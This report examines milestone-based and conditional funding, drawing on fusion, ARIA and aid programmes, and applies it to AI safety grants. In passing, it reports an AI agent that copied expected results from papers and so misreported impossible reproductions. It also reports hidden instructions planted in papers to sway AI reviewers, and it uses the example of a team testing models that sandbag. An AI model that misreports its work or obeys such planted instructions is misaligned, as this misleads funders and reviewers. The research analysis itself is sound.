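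Ten of the 221 tasks were impossible because data or code was missing, and both agents recognised all ten. When the agents could also read the original paper, Claude Code recognised only 63%. It tended to take the expected number from the paper instead of reporting that the number couldn't be calculated. For a donor, that would mean a false pass in more than a third of such cases. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) raises a similar concern, that an AI analysis may agree with a paper because it followed the paper closely and not because it is more accurate.

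In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) avoided this by hiding the results from their agents, which got the data and a description of the methods from 48 papers and had to write the code themselves. The three best agents found an effect in the same direction as the paper 85–91% of the time. Most errors arose because the papers didn't describe their methods fully, so a check like this would wrongly fail some honest teams that write vaguely. An AI reviewer should therefore see the grant agreement and a full account of the methods, but not the results until it has produced its own. All these tests used social science, where rerunning an analysis needs little computing power, whereas retraining forty AI models would cost more however capable the reviewer.

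AI reviewers are less dependable when they judge a paper by reading it. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) describes a study in which 45 scientists rated reviews of papers from *Nature* journals and found AI reviewers better than the top human ones on some dimensions. But the survey cites evidence that AI reviewers give higher scores than people do and are lenient towards low-quality work, which a gate is supposed to stop.

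Authors can also manipulate AI reviewers. Some papers at a 2025 machine-learning conference contained hidden instructions to review them favourably, and *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026) found that current models are still vulnerable to such tricks. A team could get a similar result without cheating by running the same AI model on its own draft and revising until the paper passes.

A funder who hires a human reviewer may still get a review written by AI. According to *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing*, a detection company flagged 21% of the 75,800 reviews at the ICLR 2026 conference as entirely AI-written. When reviewers use AI openly, it may mostly save them time. *Are we still able to recognize pearls?* (2026) cites an experiment in which AI assistance reduced reviewers' workload but did not significantly improve their reviews.

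AI also makes superficial work cheaper to produce. In the payment example, honest work cost $600,000 and superficial work $200,000, and the donor had to hold back $667,000 of the $1 million grant. If AI cuts the cost of superficial work to $50,000 while honest work still needs the same experiments, the donor has to hold back $917,000, assuming superficial work still passes 30% of the time. If better writing also raises its chance of passing to 50%, the amount rises to $1.4 million, which is more than the grant. But if AI reruns lower that chance to 10%, the amount is $688,000, close to where it started. Donors can therefore expect AI to help most where the reviewer can rerun or measure the work, and to make conditional payment harder where the reviewer can only read about it.

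## Two research programmes that paid by stage: US fusion and UK Safeguarded AI

Two governments have recently tried to pay for research in stages. The US Department of Energy pays fusion companies a fixed sum for each milestone it confirms they have met, but the department struggled to agree terms and to check results on time. In Britain, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public funder of high-risk research, built decision points into a £59 million AI safety programme. It then cancelled an £18 million grant before choosing a winner, because it decided the planned work was no longer worth the money.

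### Fixed payments for fusion milestones

*Retrospective on the Design and Implementation of the Milestone-Based Fusion Development Program* (2026) is an account of the US programme by Hsu, Wurzel and Subramanian, three former officials who worked on it. They had no financial interest in the companies while in government, but Hsu and Wurzel now have a financial interest in some of them, and some are clients of Subramanian's employer. These ties are a reason for caution about their praise for the programme and their calls for more public money and lighter terms, which the companies also want.

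The department took the idea from NASA's Commercial Orbital Transportation Services programme (COTS), which developed new launch vehicles with private companies, including SpaceX, and paid them by milestone. Hsu and colleagues write that COTS saved taxpayers significant sums and is credited with making the commercial launch industry possible. The Fusion Industry Association, a trade body, began lobbying for a similar fusion programme in about 2018, and Congress authorised one in 2020.

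The law lets the department pay a company only after the company has met particular technical milestones. The two sides agree a fixed sum for each milestone, which must be less than half the cost of reaching it. The company's investors therefore finance the work and carry most of the risk. Because the payment doesn't depend on what the company spent, the department needs only a rough cost estimate with a short justification, not detailed accounts. After five years, each company should have either a preliminary engineering design for a pilot power plant or a large improvement in the performance of its fusion concept.

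The department expected to choose three to five companies, but in May 2023 it chose eight, with about $50 million to share over the first 18 months. Hsu and Wurzel had argued for all eight because any single approach to fusion might fail. They accepted that each company would get less, and hoped the best would emerge by the time Congress provided more money.

Each company proposed its own milestones, starting from the ones it had already set with its investors. A few were compulsory, including proof that it had enough money to do the work, an early plant design and a technology roadmap. Business milestones were usually simple and might need only a bank statement or a licence application as proof. Officials pushed harder on the technical ones. They wouldn't accept "build and test a magnet" without a performance target, and they repeatedly asked each company what result would make it confident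 that it had removed a major risk.

To claim a payment, a company submits a written report. For some milestones, an official only has to check a document. For hardware or modelling milestones, outside experts review the data by video call or at the company's site. Staff from two national laboratories help find the experts and schedule the reviews. Alan Lindenmoyer, who managed COTS and now advises the fusion programme, gave officials the motto "insight and not oversight". Hsu and colleagues argue that the companies and their investors should largely decide which risks to take, because they are putting up most of the money.

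By September 2026, the department had committed $115.1 million and paid $36.5 million.

| Company | Committed ($ million) | Paid ($ million) | Private investment ($ million) | Committed as a share of private investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFS | 33.1 | 9.7 | 3,908 | 0.8% |
| Zap Energy | 17.8 | 4.0 | 324 | 5% |
| Thea Energy | 13.7 | 3.0 | 130 | 11% |
| Xcimer Energy | 13.5 | 8.5 | 165 | 8% |
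| Realta Fusion | 12.5 | 3.1 | 45 | 28% |
| Type One Energy | 9.5 | 3.0 | 175 | 5% |
| Tokamak Energy | 7.5 | 3.0 | 274 | 3% |
| Focused Energy | 7.5 | 2.2 | 267 | 3% |
| All eight | 115.1 | 36.5 | 5,288 | 2% |

Some of the gap between committed and paid funds is intended, because the department pays only for confirmed results, and some comes from delays. The last column roughly shows how much influence the money could have. Realta would probably work hard to avoid losing a sum equal to more than a quarter of its private investment, while CFS might barely notice losing its award.

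### A year of negotiation

The department announced the eight companies on 31 May 2023. By 6 June 2024 all of them had signed, just in time for a White House event that had become the deadline. They had largely settled the milestones in the first month or two and spent the rest of the year on the legal terms.

The department's contracting staff started from its standard terms, which are written for projects where the government pays for most or all of the work. The companies were paying for most of it themselves and wanted something closer to a prize, where they would meet a milestone, collect the money and owe nothing further. The hardest arguments were over the government's rights to use the companies' inventions and data, and which inventions the companies had to report. The eight companies began to share information and in effect negotiated as a bloc. After six months of stalemate, the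 Energy Secretary's office stepped in. The law had allowed more flexible terms, but the staff had very little experience of using them.

Even the final terms gave the government some rights over inventions linked to particular milestones, and many companies responded by narrowing or dropping those milestones. If a milestone for a new magnet pays $2 million, for example, but the company expects the government's rights to cost it $3 million later, it will probably leave the magnet out of the agreement and build it with its investors' money. The government then has no part in checking the magnet and loses a chance to involve its own laboratories, which was one of the programme's aims. A donor negotiating with a large AI developer could have the same problem and end up with milestones that cover only the work the developer doesn't mind showing to outsiders.

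Many companies had already met their early milestones, or were close to meeting them, by the time they signed. The payments for those milestones came too late to change how the companies did the work, although the companies may have been counting on the money.

Hsu and colleagues think the department should have drafted a model agreement, with comments from industry, before it invited applications. This would have brought out the disputes sooner, though Hsu and colleagues doubt it would have saved time overall. A group of AI safety donors could try this with little effort by publishing a shared template and asking likely grantees which terms they would refuse.

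### Slow reviews and late milestones

The companies generally valued the experts' advice, but several complained that reviewers asked open-ended questions that went well beyond the agreed criteria, which delayed the department's decision on whether a company had met its milestone. The criteria were also sometimes unclear. For the early plant designs, neither the companies nor the reviewers were sure how much detail was enough.

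A reviewer who notices a serious flaw outside the agreed criteria should mention it. To keep this from delaying payment, the donor can ask for a certificate that covers only those criteria and a separate letter of advice. The bank or donor pays based on the certificate, and the team can take its time considering the letter.

Officials also found it hard to recruit enough experts without conflicts of interest. US fusion research is a small field in which many people work together, and the programme almost never uses reviewers from other countries. Reviews, payments and changes to the agreements tended to take months instead of weeks. A fusion company can cover such a delay with investors' money. The four-person sandbagging team, spending about $50,000 a month, would need another $150,000 to get through a three-month wait for payment.

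Uncertain budgets added to the delays. Congress authorised $415 million over seven years but decides each year how much to provide, and by 2026 it had provided $200 million in total. Neither side could be sure how much money the next stage would have. COTS had all of its $500 million at the start, and Lindenmoyer has repeatedly told the fusion officials that this was important for planning. A private donor could offer similar certainty by putting the money in escrow.

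The first stage was supposed to last 18 months. In September 2026, nearly 28 months after the signing, some companies were still completing its final deliverables, which were early plant designs and technology roadmaps. The department had confirmed these for most of the eight companies, and four had published the research behind their designs in special issues of journals. Many were still negotiating milestones for the second stage. Slow reviews contributed to the delay, and some companies also spent more than a year arranging to work with a national laboratory.

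### Whether validation helped the companies raise money

Hsu and colleagues consider validation the programme's strongest effect so far. Fusion is difficult for investors to judge, so a government-organised review could reassure them that a company has achieved what it claims. Since their selection, the eight companies have raised over $25 of private money for every dollar the department committed, or over $7 excluding CFS. Thea raised $100 million after the department confirmed its early plant design, and CFS closed a $1 billion investment after the department confirmed a magnet test.

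None of this proves that the fusion programme caused the investment, and there are good reasons to doubt how much it did. Business and financial viability counted for 30% of each application's score, so officials deliberately favoured companies that looked able to raise money. CFS had already raised more than $2 billion when it joined. A successful magnet test would also impress investors even without government confirmation. The ratio of private to public money is a poor measure of the programme's influence, because it also rises when the government spends less. If the department had committed half as much and investors had put in the same amount, the ratio would have been over 50 to 1.

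A fairer test would compare companies that narrowly won with companies that narrowly lost. Officials thought two other applicants deserved funding, but two companies would be too few to settle the question, even if their later fundraising were well documented.

Some companies asked to join without being paid, which is better evidence that they value validation. Under these "zero-payment" awards, the department would have negotiated and reviewed a company's milestones, and the company would have avoided most of the paperwork. Officials considered offering them to the two runners-up but couldn't get approval, partly because Congress had authorised a programme that pays companies. Asking to join is easy, though, and none of these companies had to prove their interest by going through a review. Companies can also keep the details of their milestones confidential for up to 30 years, so investors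 may hear mainly about the milestones that were met.

A similar service might help a small AI safety team trying to convince donors who can't judge its research. One donor would pay only for the review, and the team could show the result to everyone else. But the review would take up scarce reviewers' time, and somebody would still have to fund the research itself.

### The £18 million competition

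ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme set out to build AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. For example, an AI system might propose how to balance an electricity grid. A "gatekeeper" would then check the proposal against a mathematical model of the grid and a set of safety requirements, and block it if the risk was too high. ARIA divided the programme into a toolkit for writing these models and proofs, the machine learning needed to make the gatekeeper work, and practical applications.

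*Safeguarded AI* (2025), ARIA's February 2025 call for proposals for the toolkit, offered three to six teams a total of £14.2 million to develop software and user interfaces over 27 to 30 months, with a conventional "go/no-go" decision after the first 12 months. To continue, the software teams had to show that they could work out in detail what the software needed to do, and the interface teams had to design and test a few interfaces. ARIA could also stop or redirect a project to match the programme's "evolving priorities", so meeting the criteria didn't guarantee the remaining money.

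ARIA wanted one organisation to do all the machine learning work, and ran a two-stage competition to choose it. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), the April call for the first stage, offered a total of £1 million to up to five teams. Each team would have the equivalent of one or two people working on a full proposal for three and a half months. ARIA hoped this would produce more good proposals and reduce the risk of making the large second-stage award. Teams without first-stage funding could also enter the second stage, and ARIA warned that it might choose nobody.

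The second call followed in June, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025) set out the conditions for the £18 million. The work could be dangerous in the wrong hands, so the winner had to have excellent cybersecurity and a board whose sole mission was to ensure the organisation developed and released its technology for the benefit of humanity. It also had to be a UK-based nonprofit. Companies and universities couldn't host the work because ARIA didn't expect them to meet its standards for governance and security. An AI company could set up an affiliated nonprofit, but only with a separate board and legal structure. Applicants had up to 40 pages to explain how they would run the organisation and up to 10 for the research.

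These were entry requirements more than milestones. ARIA would have judged them with help from outside experts when it chose the winner, and the technical milestones would have come afterwards. Because good governance is easier to promise in an application than to maintain for years, ARIA asked applicants how they would make important features of the organisation, such as its nonprofit status, as hard as possible to change later.

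Applicants also needed at least £3.6 million from other funders, who could make their pledges conditional on ARIA's award. Ideally, the researchers an applicant planned to hire would have signed letters agreeing to join if the applicant got the money.

### Why ARIA cancelled it

ARIA announced in November 2025 that it had abandoned the competition. In an interview, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director David Dalrymple said that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought ordinary commercial models would soon have many of the abilities ARIA was about to pay a special team to develop. He already believed he would probably choose no winner. When he mentioned this to colleagues, close to the application deadline, the agency's technology chief asked why they didn't stop immediately. Dalrymple hadn't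 realised they could. The chief executive approved the idea on a call.

The decision was reasonable on the technical side. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a later call for proposals, cites a test in which off-the-shelf models wrote programs and proved that they met a formal specification for 82% of tasks in one programming language, 44% in another and 27% in a third. But the other half of what ARIA had wanted to fund was a secure, independent nonprofit to look after the technology. Better commercial models don't create one, and Dalrymple's explanation deals only with the research.

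Stopping before the award cost ARIA little, since it had budgeted £1 million for the first stage and avoided committing another £18 million. The applicants lost more, because some had spent months on proposals of 30 to 50 pages without funding, and any outside money conditional on ARIA's award would have fallen through.

ARIA had said it would make no award if it lacked enough confidence in any of the teams. That warning didn't quite cover what happened, because ARIA lost confidence in the value of the task, however good the teams were. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now warns applicants to its current funding call more broadly that it may pause the call, close it early or make no awards in a given round.

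Later, ARIA also dropped a planned second stage for the practical applications. According to an October 2026 copy of the programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, AI progress had disproved the idea that companies might not make powerful, potentially dangerous AI openly available. First-stage projects already under way would run to their scheduled end, and the toolkit teams kept their contracts, funding and objectives. ARIA had signed no agreements for the stages it cancelled.

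### When a condition goes out of date

Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what should happen in every possible situation. In Hart's coal mine example, the contract was incomplete because nobody knew in advance which impurity would matter. In AI research, a milestone can also become pointless if somebody else solves the problem or the technology changes.

Suppose the sandbagging team gets $333,000 at signing and can earn another $667,000 at the gate, as in the earlier example where superficial work passed 30% of the time. Honest work costs $600,000 and passes 90% of the time. Halfway through, when the team has spent $300,000, a new generation of models starts to sandbag in a way the test can't detect. The hidden collection contains only older models, so the team can still reach 80%, but nobody will need the test. The outcome then depends on who can change the agreement.

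| Rule | What the donor pays from now on | What happens to the team |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can change the milestone | $600,000 on average | It spends $300,000 finishing a useless test and expects to come out $300,000 ahead from this point |
| Both sides can agree to stop | Between $300,000 and $600,000 | It accepts a payment to stop and does no more work |
| The donor can stop at once | Nothing | It has $33,000 left and four salaries to pay |
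| The donor can stop with two months' notice and must cover the team's costs | About $67,000 | It breaks even and has two months to find other work |

The first rule wastes $300,000 of work. Under the second, the two sides can renegotiate to skip that work and share the saving, but the donor still pays at least $300,000 for nothing useful. The third rule costs the donor least once the milestone has become pointless, but the team knows about the rule before it signs, so it will trust the promise less.

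A donor that might cancel has to hold back more, as does one that might run out of money. If the team sees a 20% chance that the donor will cancel after the team has done the work but before it gets paid, the amount held back rises from $667,000 to $833,000.

Covering the team's costs solves this problem. If the donor pays whatever the team has spent and takes back the rest, the team breaks even after a cancellation whether its work was honest or superficial. Its choice between the two then depends only on what happens without a cancellation, and the sum the donor has to hold back returns to $667,000. A fixed cancellation fee would make teams more willing to sign, but it wouldn't reduce the holdback to that sum, because honest and dishonest teams would collect the same fee. Covering costs requires receipts, though, which fixed payments were supposed to avoid, and a dishonest team could inflate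 its expenses.

UK public funders reserve broad powers to stop or change grants. Under ARIA's template, the *Standard Grant Funding Letter* (2024), ARIA reviews a project every quarter and can then raise or lower the grant, redefine the outputs or end the agreement. Changes need both sides' signatures, but the team can't unreasonably refuse to sign. Either side can also end the agreement for any reason with 60 days' notice. If ARIA does so, the team returns unspent money and ARIA pays certain unavoidable costs, up to the grant's maximum value.

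The Alignment Project, a UK government fund for research on making AI systems safe, gives teams less protection. The grant template from DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, sets out monthly instalments tied to deliverables, and the department pays each claim only after the team has done the work and paid for it. The template also cuts the notice for ending a grant without a specific reason from three months to 30 working days, so a small team could have about six weeks to replace its income.

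### Who decides that a milestone is out of date

A donor that has lost interest or needs the money elsewhere might call a milestone outdated. Escrow protects the team against this only if the donor can't make that decision alone. The donor and the team could let the reviewer decide. The reviewer has less reason to end the project early, but may not know what the donor now needs.

The funder and the team could also agree in advance on a trigger for ending the project. ARIA had most of what it needed to write one. It asked applicants to choose a measure for each technical goal, test off-the-shelf tools on it, and predict how the results would change over two years, allowing for general progress in AI. ARIA and the team could have agreed that if an off-the-shelf model reached the team's final target, the team would stop and ARIA would cover its costs. Such a term wouldn't have prevented the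 cancellation, which was based on a forecast and came before anyone had signed. It would have protected a winning team once it had signed, because ARIA couldn't have stopped the project over progress in off-the-shelf models until one had reached the target.

No trigger can cover everything, so the two sides will sometimes have to renegotiate, which can weaken the original condition. Suppose the sandbagging team reaches 74% at the deadline and says it could reach 80% with three more months. If the donor wants the test, extending the deadline is probably sensible. But if the team expects an extension from the start, it has little reason to hurry. One solution is to allow an extension but reduce the final payment by an amount agreed at the start. For fusion, Hsu and colleagues similarly recommend dropping companies that fail to meet their milestones and giving less money to those making slower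 progress.

### Eight-week targets

After the cancellation, ARIA moved to much shorter stages. In May 2026 it offered £20 million for teams to build important security software, such as protection for critical infrastructure, and use AI to help prove mathematically that it works as intended. Each project lasts 10 to 15 months and runs in eight-week cycles. The team builds and verifies for six weeks, an independent "red team" tries to break the result for one week, and the team spends the last week reviewing the cycle and choosing a new target with ARIA. By October, ARIA was funding eight projects.

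ARIA plans to fund a team for about a year but fixes the technical goal for only two months at a time, so it can replace an outdated goal without cancelling the project. ARIA could still ask the team for something unreasonable, since it must approve each new target.

The checking takes substantial money and time. ARIA budgeted £2 million to £3 million for the red team, or 10–15% of the total, and the builders spend a quarter of each cycle being tested or planning the next one. The red team can't also be one of the builders, but it can watch their work throughout, so it already knows something about that work when its one week of testing begins.

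The red team's contract ties its payments to these cycles. ARIA judges the builders' success partly by the red team's findings, which also help the builders choose their next target. Under the ARIA call, the builders receive research grants, with no stated payment for surviving an attack, so they have less reason to choose an easy target or hide a weakness than they would if each cycle's money depended on the result. The approach suits software that an expert can attack within a week. A team working on a theory of why models sandbag might have nothing to test after eight weeks, or even eight months.

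## What happened when aid was paid on verified results

Most of the evidence on paying only for verified results comes from foreign aid. Since 2000, donors and governments have put over $19 billion into performance-based financing, which typically pays clinics for each service they deliver (Gorman, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025, *A results to action framework for community verification*). They also paid for research on whether it worked. De Walque, Kandpal and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Effective Coverage in Health*, count 26 finished or ongoing impact evaluations of World Bank health pilots alone. Aid suits this kind of research because a country may have hundreds of clinics offering the same services, so researchers can randomly choose which ones are paid on verified results and then ask households what care they received.

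### Gavi's payments for vaccinated children

In the early 2000s Gavi, an international alliance that funds vaccines in poorer countries, began paying governments $20 for each additional child who had received three doses of the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. The governments counted the children themselves, and auditors assessed whether each country's reporting was reliable.

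*Tracking progress towards universal childhood immunisation and the impact of global initiatives* (Lim, Stein and colleagues, 2008) compared official counts of vaccinated children with household surveys. In the 51 countries that received payments, governments reported 13.9 million additional vaccinated children up to 2006. The surveys implied 7.4 million, with a margin of nearly 2 million either way. Gavi had paid $290 million, about twice what the surveys would have justified, or about $39 for each additional child implied by the surveys. Niger and Mali reported almost 100% coverage when surveys put it near 50%. Eight countries undercounted their progress, so some of the errors were probably just bad record-keeping.

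The payments seem to have made the exaggeration worse. Lim and colleagues found that the gap between official and surveyed coverage was significantly wider under the scheme, after allowing for differences between countries and years. But Gavi hadn't chosen the countries at random, and David Bishai of Johns Hopkins called the pattern "suggestive, but not conclusive" in a commentary quoted in HealthDay's *Independent audit of global child immunizations urged*. Sandefur and Glassman (2014), in *The Political Economy of Bad Data*, also concluded that African governments misreported vaccinations to donors who paid by result. Governments can be misled too. When some began to fund primary schools per pupil, official enrolment figures diverged from survey estimates.

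Gavi froze the payments in December 2008 (*GAVI halts reward payments*, Development Today) and later abandoned the scheme. In 2014 it introduced stricter rules for a newer set of performance payments. *GAVI Moves on Better Data Verification* (Fan and McQueston, 2014) lists the main ones: an independent check on the quality of official data, two household surveys every five years, and an explanation for any gap above 5%.

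These rules make exaggeration easier to catch, but governments don't seem to have become more honest in their reporting. The Center for Global Development's *Routine Vaccination Data Is Becoming Systematically Biased Toward Optimism* compares governments' figures with corrected estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) and UNICEF. The average correction to low-income countries' figures was less than one percentage point in 1999, but by 2017 it was a cut of six points. Nobody knows why, and the agencies may have become stricter. The comparison covers vaccination reports in general, so it isn't a direct test of the 2014 rules.

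### Complete records and missing patients

Gavi relied on the governments' own count. A programme in Zimbabwe checked much more carefully and still had trouble. The Gates Foundation paid a nonprofit, Population Services International (PSI), for each circumcision it carried out, because circumcision lowers men's risk of catching HIV. PSI's clinic staff earned a fee for each one on top of their base pay. Verifiers, some of whom worked for PSI, checked the paper records and then tried to find a random 10% of the patients.

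Of the records, 94% were sufficiently complete. But verifiers could interview only 55% of the 3,676 patients they looked for, and 17% of those interviewed gave answers that didn't fit the record. The verifiers confirmed 45% of the sample. Some of the missing patients had moved, and others, including boys who hadn't told their parents, had given false names to avoid a follow-up visit. Most verifiers also suspected staff of inventing patients, and three said they had arrived at a clinic to find nurses filling in forms with no patients there.

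Gorman and colleagues found no correlation between how well a clinic's records did when checked and how many of its patients confirmed having had the procedure. Checking the records therefore did not show which clinics had performed the procedures.

PSI reduced the future pay of staff whose patients failed verification, and dismissed those it judged to have committed fraud. *Factors associated with overreporting based on community verification results* (Gorman, Arce and colleagues, 2025) found that the odds of a mismatch were 61% lower in the second round of checks than in the first. The penalties may have helped, although better record-keeping could have had the same effect. The study also found a problem with paying more for the patients a donor most wants to reach. PSI and its recruiters earned more for patients aged 15 to 29, and records for that group were more than twice as likely to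 fail the check.

### The same money without the condition

If a clinic does better after a donor starts paying it for results, the reason may be that it has more money. A trial in Rwanda separated the effect of paying for results from the effect of extra money. The government had decided to pay health centres for 14 services for mothers and children, each at its own rate. A health centre earned $4.59 for each birth there, according to *The effect of performance-based financing on illness, care-seeking and treatment among children*. Local committees checked the centres' claims before paying.

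Basinga and colleagues (2011) studied 166 facilities. According to *Drivers of improved health sector performance in Rwanda*, half of them, chosen at random, began to receive these payments in 2006, while the others stayed on traditional funding for almost two years. The government raised the second group's budgets by an equivalent amount, without conditions. Rwanda was also expanding health insurance and encouraging women to give birth in clinics at the time. Because both groups were subject to those policies, comparing them can show the effect of the payments in a way that national trends can't.

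Births in facilities rose by 23% more in the group with the condition, and the quality of antenatal care improved by a modest 0.16 standard deviations. The share of women who made at least four antenatal visits didn't increase. The review *How can human resources for health interventions contribute to sexual, reproductive, maternal, and newborn healthcare quality* reports that the effect was greatest on services that paid the most and needed the least effort from staff.

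De Walque and colleagues later combined the Rwandan data with similar comparisons from Cameroon, Nigeria, Zambia and Zimbabwe. Some clinics were paid for each service they provided. In Nigeria, for example, a clinic might earn $12 for a birth, $1.20 for an antenatal visit and $0.80 for a fully immunised child. Other clinics got unconditional money to spend as they saw fit. Both groups often did better than clinics with ordinary funding. Performance pay beat unconditional money on only one measure, births in facilities, even where the unconditional clinics had received significantly less.

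This is probably the most important result in the aid literature for a donor considering conditional grants. Most of its authors work for the World Bank, which had backed performance pay in dozens of countries, so they had little reason to play down its benefits. *Results-based financing in health* (McIsaac, Kutzin and colleagues, 2018) reports that in Zambia, many of the clinics meant to receive unconditional money didn't get all of it and had little say over how to spend it. That made the comparison imperfect, but it should have made performance pay look better.

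Performance pay could do little to improve care because low effort was only part of the problem. In five African countries, health workers carried out 50–60% of the steps the WHO considers essential in antenatal care. Up to a third of what they missed was care they had the knowledge and equipment to provide. They missed the rest for reasons that a bonus would not fix, such as a lack of syphilis tests at the clinic or a lack of training.

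### Work that earned nothing extra

In Cameroon and Nigeria, performance pay led staff to skip some tasks more often even though they could have done them. This fits the economic theory that paying people for some tasks can draw their effort away from others. However, *Evidence on result-based financing in maternal and child health* describes a study in Mozambique that found paying for 18 services did not harm the services left out of the scheme. That study matched similar clinics after the fact instead of assigning them at random, so it is weaker evidence than a randomized trial.

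The usual remedy is to pay for quality as well as quantity. In Benin, clinics' bonuses depended partly on a checklist of about 100 items, and health centres' average score rose from 39% to 71% in under four years. But most of the items concerned equipment and the condition of the clinic, and a clinic can buy a blood pressure cuff without using it properly. Across the programmes that de Walque and colleagues reviewed, equipment improved much more than care did. A pilot in Kyrgyzstan had better results from training staff on anatomical models. Their clinical care improved significantly, although they received no performance pay.

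### The Educate Girls bond

Educate Girls, an Indian nonprofit, enrols girls who are out of school and runs extra lessons for boys and girls. From 2015 to 2018 it worked in rural Rajasthan under a development impact bond, in which an investor pays for a programme and a donor repays the investor if an evaluator confirms the results. The UBS Optimus Foundation provided $270,000, and the Children's Investment Fund Foundation promised to repay the foundation with a return. About 80% of the repayment depended on how much children learned and 20% on how many girls enrolled.

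IDinsight, a nonprofit research firm, randomly assigned half of 282 villages to the programme and tested about 12,000 children in reading, maths and English. *Educate Girls Development Impact Bond* (Kitzmüller, McManus and colleagues, 2018) reports that Educate Girls reached 160% of the learning target and 116% of the enrolment target. The partners had lowered the learning target by 16% in the first year, but the result also beat the original target. UBS got its money back plus about $144,000, a return of 15% a year.

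#### Discouraging easy cases

A charity paid by test scores has a reason to avoid weak pupils. If the bond had paid for the average gain per child, each struggling girl whom Educate Girls brought into school could have lowered the charity's score. The partners instead paid for the total gain of all children in the programme villages minus the total gain in the comparison villages, so a new pupil could only help. Testers also visited absent children at home, which stopped schools from improving their results by keeping their weakest pupils away on test day.

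Under this rule, the newly enrolled girls accounted for 14% of the measured gains. That figure is probably too high, because the evaluators gave children who had missed the first test the lowest possible starting score and had no matching group of girls in the comparison villages. Without the newly enrolled girls, Educate Girls would still have beaten the target by 38%.

Donors elsewhere have tried paying more for harder cases. A clinic in Benin earned about $15 for a normal birth and another $12 if the mother was among the poorest in the community. It isn't clear how well performance pay reaches poorer patients in general. De Walque and colleagues found that it narrowed the gap in quality of care between rich and poor women in one case and widened it in another.

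#### What the control group added

Educate Girls' programme had an effect about three times larger in maths and English than in Hindi. Children in the programme made their largest gains in Hindi, but children in the comparison villages learned almost as much Hindi without any help. If Educate Girls had looked only at the children in its programme, it might have decided to teach more Hindi.

The enrolment figures had no such comparison, because a census of the other villages would have cost too much. IDinsight's staff visited the schools and checked whether each girl's name was on the register. They confirmed nearly all the names, but many of the girls later dropped out again or moved away.

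After two years Educate Girls had reached only 52% of its learning target. In the third year it introduced a new curriculum and home visits for children who were often absent, and two-thirds of the total gain came that year. Kitzmüller and colleagues credit the combination of flexible money and regular data. They may be right, but nobody ran the same programme under an ordinary grant to compare. Brookings, a think tank that followed the bond throughout, concluded that the field "still lacks rigorous evidence" on how impact bonds compare with other ways of paying (quoted in Slobig 2018, *Safeena Husain on Breaking the Cycle of Illiteracy*). Educate Girls also gave its pupils the same kind of test six times in the final year, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Practice alone seems unlikely to explain why half of the children who had all three years of lessons could do division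 by the end, compared with less than a quarter of the others.

An impact bond could cover the cash shortfall that conditional grants create. In the sandbagging example where superficial work passed 30% of the time, an honest team was $267,000 short before the gate. An investor could lend the team that sum for a year and be repaid only if it passed, which honest teams do 90% of the time. To earn 15% on average, the investor would need to receive about $341,000 after a pass. But when an investor takes on the team's risk, much of the incentive to pass also moves from the team to the investor. In Rajasthan, UBS would have lost money if the children had learned nothing, while Educate Girls had already received its funding.

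### What the checking cost

Checking thousands of small claims is expensive. These figures measure slightly different things, so they give only a rough comparison.

| Programme | What the figure covers | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Benin, 2013–14 | All verification | About $0.50 for every $1 paid to clinics |
| Burundi, pilot | All verification | 25–30% of the budget |
| Burundi, national programme | All verification | 16% of total costs |
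| Zambia, 2012–14 | A single external check, not the routine ones | 1.5% of $15 million |

Antony, Bertone and Barthes, who had all worked on the programme, reported Benin's figure in *Exploring implementation practices in results-based financing* (2017). Verification took up 67% of the field staff's time, which left them little for helping clinics improve. Clinics waited up to eight months for their bonuses. When officials found inflated claims, they usually preferred to talk to the clinic instead of fining it, so much of the expense achieved nothing. Benin eventually suspended its patient interviews, which accounted for most of the cost, because nobody was using the results.

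A cheaper approach is to audit the clinics most likely to over-report. Grover, Bauhoff and Friedman (2019), in *Using supervised learning to select audit targets in performance-based financing in health*, tested this on data from 140 Zambian clinics. In any quarter, 15–23% of clinics over-reported by enough to raise their bonus at least 10%, but 58% did not do so at any point in the year. A machine-learning model identified the over-reporting clinics better than random sampling did. However, Grover and colleagues counted a clinic as over-reporting when its claims exceeded its own registers. A model trained on such data could miss a clinic that invents patients and enters them in the register, as verifiers suspected had happened in the Zimbabwean circumcision programme.

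Zimbabwe's wider clinic-payment scheme began to target its checks in 2014. In 2017, part of the scheme dropped an outside check by the University of Zimbabwe to save money. *Results-based financing as a strategic purchasing intervention* reports no evidence of significant gaming there, which is reassuring only if the remaining checks would have found it.

### What carries over to safety research

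AI safety donors can't copy the household survey, which worked because the people being paid were not involved in it. The closest equivalent for the sandbagging team is the hidden collection of models. A donor who reads only the team's experiment logs is relying on the team's own records, as the Zimbabwean verifiers did before they looked for patients. For a policy report or a theoretical paper, there may be nobody to ask.

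Donors also can't easily run a trial to test whether conditional grants work. Even if 60% of safety projects succeeded under conditional grants and only 40% under discretionary ones, a trial would need about 97 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With four people per project, that is 776 people, more than half of Marcus Abramovitch's rough estimate of 1,400 for the whole field. Donors will have to rely on a few cases and on evidence from other fields.

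The high cost of checking matters less for large research grants, which involve far fewer claims. The reluctance to impose penalties could easily affect these grants too, because the donor, the reviewer and the team may well know one another. An escrow holder that pays only on the reviewer's certificate would at least stop the donor from quietly overlooking a failure.

Educate Girls' payment rule could be used here almost unchanged. Suppose the sandbagging team's test catches 18 of 20 models that use familiar tricks, or 90%. The team then extends the test to ten models that hide their abilities in ways that are harder to detect, and it catches four. The test now catches 22 models instead of 18, but its rate has fallen to 73%, below the 80% milestone. If the donor paid for each model caught, with a limit on false alarms, the team would have no reason to avoid the hard ones.

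The World Bank's comparison is harder to apply here, because safety researchers and rural clinics lack different things. Still, it gives donors a reason to ask what is holding a team back. If the team lacks computing power or an engineer, a conditional grant delays the money that would help. A donor should also compare a conditional grant with an unconditional grant of the same size, rather than with no grant.

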